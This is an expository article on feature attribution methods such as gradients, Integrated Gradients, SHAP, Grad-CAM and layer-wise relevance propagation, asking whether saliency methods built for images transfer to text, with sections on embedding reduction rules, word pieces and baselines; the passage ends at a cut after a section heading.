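# Feature attribution across data types: do saliency methods made for images work on text?

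## What a feature attribution is, in an image and in a sentence

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each feature of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For example, the input might be a photograph and the output the score that a classifier gives the label "cardinal". The features are usually pixels in a photograph, and words or parts of words in a sentence. Software then displays the numbers as a saliency map, a heatmap over the input in which strong colour marks high numbers.

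A saliency map over a photograph of a bird might highlight the beak, much as one over a film review highlights the word "dull". The same algorithm may well have produced both maps, since researchers took methods they had developed or first tried on image classifiers and applied them to language models. But does the map over the review help a reader understand its model as well as the map over the bird does?

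Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat a network as a function F that turns a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a score. An attribution is another list of the same length, (a₁, …, aₙ), in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of a feature. They argue for using a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Their baseline is a black picture for images and a list of zeros for text.

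An attribution has completeness if its scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each score can then be read as a share of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the output for one molecule and all other pairs −3%.

### Pixels, tokens and embeddings

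*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an image network that reads a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Each number is a brightness at a fixed place. Raising one slightly produces another picture that nobody could tell from the original. A map needs one score per pixel, so the scores for each pixel's three colour values have to be merged, which is a small step.

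Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, learned during training. A method that scores input numbers therefore returns hundreds of scores for "dull", and someone has to decide how to combine them into one. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a reader could name. A word also can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, because the nearest thing to "dull" is a different word. Its embedding can be changed slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word.

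*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) lists the raw inputs used in several fields beside the terms that people in those fields understand. For images, the raw inputs are pixels, and the understandable terms are image patches and visual concepts such as parts and textures. For text, the raw inputs are word embeddings, and the understandable terms are words. A viewer can get from pixels to visual concepts just by looking, because pixels in their places already form a picture, but software has to relate embeddings to words before a reader has anything to look at.

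### How the methods compute their scores

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the class in question and φᵢ is the attribution to the input number xᵢ.

The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if one input number changed by a tiny amount:

φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel and called the result a class saliency map. They also used the maps to locate objects in a contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, but their training data had only labels, with no boxes around objects.

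Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input gives a first estimate of how far the score would fall if xᵢ went to zero. The factor xᵢ, or more generally the input minus the baseline, is called the input multiplier. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to small photographs and artificial DNA sequences, mainly to compare it with the paper's own method, DeepLIFT. Gradient times input did badly on the DNA sequences. The correct answer depended on two letter patterns occurring together, but the method gave high scores to only one of them.

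Both formulas break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the only feature in the model gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

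φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The feature in the example now gets a score of 1, and the method satisfies completeness in general. It was first demonstrated on two image models, two text models and a chemistry model. One of the text models sorted questions by the type of answer expected. For this model, the method gave "how many" a high score for numeric answers, as it should. It also gave "charles" a high score for yes-or-no answers, which exposed an accident of the training data.

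SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps of photographs look speckled. It adds random noise ε to the input n times and averages the gradients:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried this on ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits, and saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. They compared the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to check them against.

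Other methods need no gradient and simply take parts of the input away. Occlusion covers one patch p and records the drop in the score:

φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over ImageNet photographs. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

LIME hides many random subsets of the parts and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. It picks the weights w that minimise

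Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)² + Ω(w)

Here z′ is a list with a one for each part kept and a zero for each part hidden, z is the resulting input, π(z) gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and Ω(w) keeps the explanation short. The weights w are the attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented the method on both text and images. The parts were words in the text and superpixels (groups of neighbouring, similar pixels) in the images.

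Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The score is the average change in the expected output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. This definition does not refer to any type of data. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up to an approximation of the output, it is the only one for which the sum is exact, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

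Completeness does not determine which attribution is right. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

Two more methods reach inside the network. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of grids Aᵏ, and each cell of a grid corresponds to a region of the picture:

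map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over the cells of grid k

*Grad-CAM* (2016) applied feature attribution to image classification, captioning and answering questions about pictures. The last two tasks involve language, but the heatmap was always laid over the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

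Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

with aᵢ the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to j. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it for image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* later carried it over to documents. It is less of a separate idea than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this basic rule reduces to gradient times input when all the network's units are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

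"Made for images" fairly describes the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, occlusion, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. It is wrong for LIME and Integrated Gradients, which had text among their first examples, and it hardly applies to Shapley values. The habit of judging a map by the object it highlights did come from images. Simonyan's group checked whether the map found the object, and Smilkov's group checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. Neither check carries over to a sentence, which has no object with an outline.

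### A linear model with three inputs

Even a model with no hidden workings can get different explanations. For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ outputs 9 for the input x = (0, 2, 5).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient times input; occlusion with zeros; Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients with baseline (1, 1, 1); SHAP if the features are independent and each averages 1 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

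The gradient ranks x₁ first and x₃ last, and gradient times input reverses that order. The scores in the bottom row add up to 3 because the output is 9 for the input and 6 for that row's baseline.

Both the gradient and gradient times input are valid measures. The first shows which input would move the score most if it changed, and the second shows how the inputs make up the current score. The founding papers differ on which should be called "importance". Simonyan and colleagues motivate their saliency map with a linear model and treat the size of the weight as the importance of a pixel. Smilkov and colleagues also use a linear model, but they consider it sensible to count the product xᵢwᵢ as the contribution.

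Which reading suits a case depends on what a zero input means. Suppose the three inputs count how often "masterpiece", "moving" and "good" occur in a review. Then x₁ = 0 means that the review doesn't contain "masterpiece", so it makes sense that multiplying by the input gives that word a score of zero. But if the inputs are pixels and zero is black, the same multiplication can hide a visible object. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, yet with the input multiplier the map can never highlight the ball. In an embedding, a zero at one position means neither an absent word nor a black pixel.

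Dividing the output among features is also harder when they interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts these methods in a common notation, uses the example f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½. Gradient times input and occlusion with zeros both give each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. Such interactions are common in language. In "not good", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other.

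### Running, faithfulness and help

Saying that a method "works on text" can mean that it runs on a language model, that its scores are faithful to what the model computes, or that its heatmap helps a person.

Running a saliency method on text is easier than getting a reliable heatmap from it. LIME and occlusion need only the model's outputs, so they run on nearly any model. Gradient methods need a model that is differentiable with respect to its embeddings, as neural language models are. Grad-CAM is more restrictive because it needs convolutional grids whose cells correspond to places in the input. Any method that runs will return a heatmap, but nothing in the output shows when the heatmap is misleading.

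Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, explain why an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a cancer detector trained partly on X-rays from a specialist centre that stamps the time in a corner. Most of the cancer cases carry the stamp, so the model may learn to rely on it. If it does, a map that highlights the tumour would look right to a doctor but misrepresent what the model computes. They add that attribution scores are mathematical properties of a function, such as its sensitivity to tiny changes, and that interpreting them as "importance" requires a separate argument.

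SmoothGrad produces cleaner maps than raw gradients do, but it isn't clear that a faithful map should be clean. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad, acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradient maps might reflect something true about how networks classify. Agreement with human judgement is evidence only that an attribution is plausible, not that it is faithful, whether it highlights words or pixels.

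The early papers also tested whether attributions help people, which is a separate question. *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps let untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Ribeiro and colleagues built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this large change may come from being asked again, because the same students answered twice about the same pictures and no comparison group answered twice without explanations.

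They also tested text. Crowd workers looked at highlighted words from two classifiers that separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and had to pick the one that would do better in the real world. The classifier with the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%) because it relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers. The workers were good at choosing the better classifier when they had explanations. This is evidence that word heatmaps can help, but both classifiers treat a text as a bag of words and ignore word order, so "Posting" is the same feature wherever it appears.

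In both experiments, people also had to supply part of the explanation themselves. Zhang and colleagues call a saliency map an implicit explanation because it is only a mask over the input, which the viewer has to turn into a statement about why the model gave its answer. Viewers can do this quickly when the map highlights a patch of snow or the word "Posting". When it highlights "not", they still have to work out which other word "not" acted on, which the heatmap doesn't show.

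## From pixel gradients to word scores

Before a heatmap can highlight "not", software has to give the word a single score, and a gradient method doesn't produce one directly. It works on the word's embedding, because the word itself can't change by a small amount. For a film review and a sentiment classifier, the calculation has five steps:

1. Software splits the review into tokens and looks up each token's embedding e, a list of D numbers.
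2. The model processes the embeddings and computes the score f for a class, such as "negative".
3. A backward pass through the network computes g = ∂f/∂e for every token. One pass covers the whole text, just as one pass covers a whole picture.
4. A reduction rule turns the D numbers in g into one score φ for the token.
5. Software colours each token by its score.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4.

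### Sum, norm or dot product

Three reduction rules are common:

- Sum: φ = Σ g_d
- L2 norm: φ = √(Σ g_d²)
- Dot product: φ = Σ e_d g_d

The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding dimensions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, say that the norm measures sensitivity and the dot product measures saliency, the same distinction as between the plain gradient and gradient times input.

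The plain sum is the hardest to justify. It measures how the model's output would change if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, and there is no reason to prefer that change to any other. Rotating the embedding space and adjusting the next layer to compensate would also change the sum, even though the model's outputs, the norm and the dot product would stay the same.

There is a neat argument for the dot product. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, represent a word as a list z as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the word's own position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying z by the embedding table W gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient for the entry that holds the one is

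∂f/∂z_word = Σ (∂f/∂e_d) · W_word,d = Σ g_d e_d

This is the dot product, which is therefore the plain gradient with respect to how much of the word is present. It merges the D numbers without anyone having to pick a rule. Ding and colleagues compare z to the pixels of an image, but they discard the zeros in z because a zero there only means that the word is some other word, whereas a zero pixel is black and may still carry information. The weakness of the argument is that the gradient describes a change that can't happen, since no text contains 0.99 of the word "dull".

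An invented example shows how far the rules can disagree. Suppose that embeddings have four dimensions, and that multiplying each embedding number by its gradient gives these contributions for two tokens:

| Token | Contributions | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9, −0.8, +0.3, −0.4 | 0 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The sum here is the dot product because the gradients are already multiplied by the embedding. The sum ranks B above A, while the norm ranks A far above B.

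The sum treats A correctly if we want to know what the token added to the score. A word's dimensions are all present or all absent, so setting A's whole embedding to zero would leave the score about the same. But a sum of zero could also hide the model's strong reactions to several of A's dimensions, and a word with a slightly different mix might change the score a lot. The norm captures these reactions but loses the sign. If every contribution of A changed sign, its norm would still be 1.30, so a heatmap of norms can give "dull" and "brilliant" the same colour. The norm also loses completeness, which depends on the signs.

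Even the dot product is only a first estimate of what happens when a word goes away. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ ‖H‖ · ‖ΔX‖²

Here ΔX is the change in the embeddings and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the model's output curves. The limit grows with the square of the size of ΔX. Removing a word changes the embeddings a lot, so the estimate can be poor where the output curves sharply.

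Image attributions also need to be reduced to one score per pixel, though the reduction is much smaller. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) summed attributions over three colour channels per pixel in their image models and over 32 embedding components per word in their film-review models. Positive and negative values can cancel in either sum, but this does less damage in images. The colour channels have names and can be displayed as separate maps. Neighbouring pixels also usually belong to the same object, so its outline remains visible when a few scores cancel. A ten-word sentence has only ten scores, so losing one can change the explanation.

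### The first transfers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the gradient map from image research to sentiment classifiers. Their first heatmaps had a row for each word and a cell for each of its 60 embedding dimensions, coloured by the absolute value of the gradient. They did not yet combine these values into a single score per word. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" had high values in all three of their networks.

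For a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's heatmap highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues gave it the second clause alone, it classified that as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have relied on the first clause. They suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model. No choice of reduction would have helped, because the gradients themselves were small in the first clause.

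Researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation to text a year later. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics. They scored each word by summing relevance over the 300 dimensions of its embedding, and compared this method with scoring by the squared L2 norm of the gradient. When they deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the highest scores, accuracy fell faster with relevance propagation than with the gradient. When they started from misclassified posts and deleted the words with the lowest relevance scores first, accuracy rose, so the words with negative scores had counted against the right answer.

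Arras and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation explains the network better than gradients do, but their comparison changed both the attribution method and the way values were combined into a word score. The relevance scores were signed sums, while the gradient scores were unsigned norms. Because their network was piecewise linear, relevance propagation was nearly the same as gradient times input, so the experiment largely compared the dot product of gradient and embedding with the norm of the gradient. The test also favored the dot product, because they deleted each word by setting its embedding to zero, and the dot product estimates the effect of that change.

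Their longer paper, *What is relevant in a text document?*, compared the network with a linear classifier that only counts words. The two were about equally accurate (80.19% and 80.10%), but their heatmaps differed. In a post about space, the linear classifier's heatmap gave high scores to "the", "is" and "of", but none to "weightlessness" because the word never occurred in the training data. The network's heatmap highlighted "weightlessness" because the word's embedding resembles those of words in the training data. It also scored each occurrence of a word separately, which a model that ignores word order can't do.

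### Experiments that compare the rules

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, compared the three rules on 17-sentence documents assembled from hospital notes. They labelled a document "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation, none of them negated, so they knew which words a good attribution should find. The dot product found the most of these words in every network they tried. In one network, 50.2% of its top-ranked words were correct, against 38.2% for the norm and 33.5% for the plain sum. The plain sum and the dot product often gave the same word opposite signs. None of the rules could be expected to reach 100%, because two signs of inflammation are enough for the label and a network can label a document correctly without using the others.

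Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, got nearly the opposite result. Their models predicted whether one sentence follows from another, in several languages. They argued that a faithful method should give matching scores to corresponding words in a sentence and its translation, and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. They reduced gradient times input to word scores by taking either the mean over dimensions, which ranks words exactly as the dot product does, or the L2 norm of the products.

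| Test of gradient times input | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across translations | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Agreement with words that people highlighted | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Drop in the model's confidence after deleting top words | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Cancellation explains much of the gap. When Zaman and Belinkov first took absolute values of the plain gradient, so that nothing could cancel, the mean and the norm both scored 0.57 across translations. But a high correlation across translations is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that uses only the size of a layer's activations, without regard to the model's answer, scored 0.70 with the norm. Words may keep roughly the same activation strength in translation whether or not they affect the decision.

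The tests also handled signs differently. Sushil and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of the score, so a word with strong negative influence counted as important. Zaman and Belinkov's mean keeps the sign, which puts such a word at the bottom of the list even if people highlighted it. Their deletion test, the only one of the three that measures the effect on the output, hardly separates the rules. They attribute this to noise, because deleting words produces texts unlike any in the training data. Cancellation also matters for randomization tests, which a later section covers.

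Ding and colleagues found that the better rule depends on the network. They used attribution to work out which source word each translated word came from, and compared the answers with alignments made by people. Their table sets the dot product against the mean of the absolute gradient, the rule Li and colleagues had used for whole words. These are the error rates for German to English:

| Network | Dot product | Mean absolute gradient | Dot product with SmoothGrad | Mean absolute gradient with SmoothGrad |
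|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 33.1 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 47.5 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 39.4 |
| Transformer | 77.7 | 51.1 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

With plain gradients, the dot product won on the convolutional network and lost badly on the transformer. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the embeddings, removed the disadvantage, although it does poorly in deletion tests on text. Comparison with a human-made alignment also tests plausibility. A translation model may have good reason to use a neighbouring word, for instance to get a verb ending right, and this measure would count that as an error.

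### Grad-CAM for a text network

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to text without needing to reduce embeddings. Their classifier is a convolutional network with 150 filters, each of which slides along the text, covering two, three or four words at a time. For each filter k, the network keeps only the strongest response, v_k, which comes from a single phrase, N_k.

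Grad-CAM-Text first computes the effect of each filter on the class score f:

E_k = max(∂f/∂v_k, 0) × v_k

It then gives each word w the effects of all the phrases that contain it:

φ_w = Σ E_k, over every k for which w is in N_k

The text version skips the image version's averaging step because the text network has already reduced each filter's responses to one number. It also discards negative gradients filter by filter, whereas the image version discards negative values in the finished map. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the evidence against the class.

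Suppose one filter picks out "a very dull" with an effect of 0.5 and another picks out "very dull film" with an effect of 0.2. The word scores are then 0.5 for "a", 0.7 for both "very" and "dull", and 0.2 for "film". Finally, the method selects phrases that don't overlap, starting with the highest total score. Here it selects "a very dull", which totals 1.9, over "very dull film", which totals 1.6.

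The example also shows two limitations of the method. Every word in a phrase gets the phrase's full effect, so "very" scores the same as "dull", and words outside the selected phrases score zero. The method depends on a network that keeps one phrase per filter, so it doesn't transfer directly to other architectures.

Showing phrases gives the reader some context, but a phrase can still leave out a word that changes its meaning. The classifier scored one product review as barely positive (0.514), and Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as evidence, although the review complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The explanation may still be faithful to the classifier, because a filter that covers four words can respond to the phrase without covering "didn't".

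### Word pieces, punctuation and special tokens

Language models often split a word into several tokens, but a reader wants one score for the word. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and keeps "dull" as one token with a score of 0.4. Adding the token scores ranks "unwatchable" above "dull", at 0.6, while averaging them ranks it below, at 0.2.

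Adding the pieces' scores preserves completeness, but it can favour words that the software splits into more pieces. The bias is worst for norms, which are never negative, so each extra piece can only raise the total. Averaging removes the advantage of length, but neutral pieces can then dilute the score of a decisive one. Published practice varies when researchers merge larger units. Zaman and Belinkov added scores when two German words, "20 Uhr", matched the single English word "8pm". Sushil and colleagues averaged over the words of a phrase, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores into sentence scores. It also notes that methods based on removing text can remove a whole sentence at once, which makes merging unnecessary. These methods could also remove all the pieces of a word together.

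Punctuation gets scores too, because every token has an embedding. For the review with the uncomfortable handles, relevance propagation ranked a colon as the strongest evidence against "positive". The network may have used the colon because it separated the review's title from its text, so the ranking is not necessarily an error. Arras and colleagues did not face this question because they removed punctuation and numbers before training their classifier.

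Many models also add special tokens, for example to mark the start of a text or the boundary between sentences. These tokens don't correspond to any word in the original text, but they can receive part of the attribution. If the display leaves them out, the visible scores no longer add up to the change in output. If it includes them and one has a very high score, the colour scale stretches to fit it and the real words all look pale. Images don't have this problem because every score belongs to a visible place in the picture.

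### Current practice

Recent papers still choose different reduction rules. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses the dot product by default because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and its stability is easier to analyse mathematically. Neither reason is evidence that the scores are more faithful. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the L2 norm of the gradient to look for hidden trigger words that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. The norm suits this purpose because unusual sensitivity to a word is suspicious whichever direction the word moves the output.

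For models that generate text, researchers must also choose which output to explain. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) takes the gradient of the difference between the scores of two possible next words and adds up the absolute values. Comparing two words makes the explanation more specific, but taking absolute values hides which of them a token favoured.

Other recent work replaces or supplements the gradient. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) keeps the dot product with the embedding but replaces the gradient with a vector passed back from the answer. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was the most faithful method on factual questions, reading comprehension and film reviews. The competing methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, did much worse on the reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. *Faithfulness Evaluation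 for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which uses gradients to weight the model's internal channels, much as Grad-CAM does, and combines them with token weights from attention.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the heatmap. For text, a reader needs to know how each token's gradient was reduced to a single score, whether the score kept its sign, how the software merged word pieces, and which tokens it left out of the display. These choices can make two heatmaps of the same sentence differ even when they come from the same gradients.

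## Taking a feature away: baselines and masking

Two heatmaps of the same input can also differ because the software filled in missing features differently. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all compare the model's output with and without a feature, as do most tests of faithfulness. But an image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so the software has to replace a removed pixel with some other value. Software can delete a word from a text without replacing it, but the remaining words then form a different text.

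Sarpong and Commey list common stand-ins for an absent feature, including zeros, the average over the data, a random training example, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence. They also distinguish two meanings of "absent", in which the replacement is either chosen without regard to the rest of the input or likely given the rest. In "The film was very ___", the first approach might produce "The film was very Tuesday". The second might fill in "good", which gives a normal sentence but adds an opinion the reviewer may not have held. The two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent of each other, and pixels and words are not independent.

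### Black pixels and missing words

| Stand-in | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Black pixels | Pixels that were already black get no score |
| Grey or mean-colour pixels | The model may react to the flat patch and its edges |
| Blurred pixels | Colour and rough shape remain, so the feature is still partly there |
| Deleted word | The remaining words may make a different statement |
| Zero embedding or padding token | The numbers may happen to resemble a real word |
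| Mask token | Many models have none, and a classifier's own training data may not contain it |

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, for the same reason that gradient times input misses a black ball on a white background. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) call this problem baseline blindness in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, where one example is a photograph of a dark ski mask. A white baseline would have the same problem with white pixels.

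They use random noise as the baseline and average the results over 16 noise images, so that no pixel matches its baseline every time. They compared 15 methods on three collections of photographs and two classifiers. As they removed the highest-scoring pixels, the average area under the model's confidence curve was 0.090 for the noise baselines and 0.264 for the black baseline. A lower area means that the method found pixels with more influence on the model.

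Kavak and Wachinger also tested methods that replace the straight line from baseline to input with a curved path through generated images. By completeness, the path can't change the sum of the scores, only how it is divided among the pixels. Straightening the curved paths caused no consistent loss of quality. They conclude that the reported gains of such methods came largely from using a baseline other than black.

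Deleting a word from a text can leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" does this, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment. A sentiment classifier will probably call "The film is good" positive with high confidence, so "not" gets a high score as evidence for "negative". The score correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but a reader could take it to mean that "not" is a negative word in itself. Greying out part of a photograph damages the picture, which may itself change the output, but it rarely produces a convincing photograph of something else.

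A black picture visibly shows nothing, but an embedding baseline is harder to judge, because a list of zeros might lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, makes this objection to the padding token, which fills out shorter texts to a common length and has an untrained embedding. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which BERT and similar models learn to process during pretraining by predicting the random words it replaces. GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, has no mask token.

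### Integrated Gradients with real words

Halfway between a black picture and a photograph is a darker photograph. Halfway between the padding token and "good" is a list of numbers that belongs to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may be unreliable, because the model learned to process only the embeddings of actual words. Their method, DIG for short, bends the path so that it passes close to real words:

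1. Start at the embedding w of the word to explain, with the padding token's embedding w′ as the baseline.
2. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to w and choose one as the anchor. One version of DIG picks the word that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3.
3. Adjust the anchor so that the path never turns back. Keep each of its numbers that lies between the corresponding numbers in w and w′. Replace every other number with one that lies 1/m of the way from w to w′, where m is the number of steps.
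4. Make the adjusted anchor the next point on the path, and repeat from step 2, starting from the anchor word.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point. Add up the products over the path and over the embedding dimensions to get the word's score.

Suppose w is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (3, 5) and m is 10. The 3 stays because it lies between 4 and 0. The 5 doesn't lie between 2 and 0, so 1.8 replaces it. The next point is (3, 1.8), which is no longer a word. DIG's points are closer to real words than those on a straight line, but they aren't words themselves. For the language model DistilBERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 with a straight line to 0.229 with DIG.

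Sanyal and Ren tested three language models on three collections of reviews, and report that DIG beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST-2, removing the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the model's confidence by 0.310 with DIG and by 0.248 with Integrated Gradients. Some margins were tiny or absent, as for RoBERTa on another collection, where the drops were 0.148 and 0.149 respectively. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred DIG, though this is evidence only of plausibility. Choosing anchors carefully helped little on the longer IMDB reviews, where random anchors from the whole vocabulary kept about 90% of DIG's advantage on one measure.

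Enguehard had a different objection to the straight line. Integrated Gradients changes every word of a sentence at once, so midway along the path none of the original words is intact, and the blended sentence may mean something else or nothing at all. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) changes one word at a time. It replaces word i with the mask token, keeps the other words as they are, and moves only that word's embedding along a straight line back to its original value:

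φᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − maskⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Here x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, and j indexes the embedding dimensions. SIG repeats this for every word, then divides all the scores by a common factor.

Enguehard compared the methods with both baselines. These are the drops in confidence after removing the top 20% of words from SST-2 sentences, so higher is better:

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
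|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| DIG, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| SIG, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| DIG, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| SIG, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

With the padding token as the baseline, DIG beats Integrated Gradients on all three models. With the mask token, Integrated Gradients does better than DIG does with either baseline. Changing the baseline therefore helped more than replacing the straight path with DIG's, as Kavak and Wachinger also found for images. Enguehard takes the result as evidence against the idea that an explanation has to account for the gaps between words in embedding space.

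SIG's lead is not very surprising, because methods do well on this test by finding the words whose removal matters, and SIG directly measures the effect of removing each word. Completeness holds for each word separately, so before the final division a word's score equals F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ). This is the word's occlusion score with the mask token as the cover, which takes one extra run of the model and no gradients to compute. Enguehard did not include occlusion in the comparison. SIG is slow on long texts, and explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days.

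*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) nevertheless returned to curved paths near real words. It reported better results than existing methods on almost all of its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### Retraining after removal

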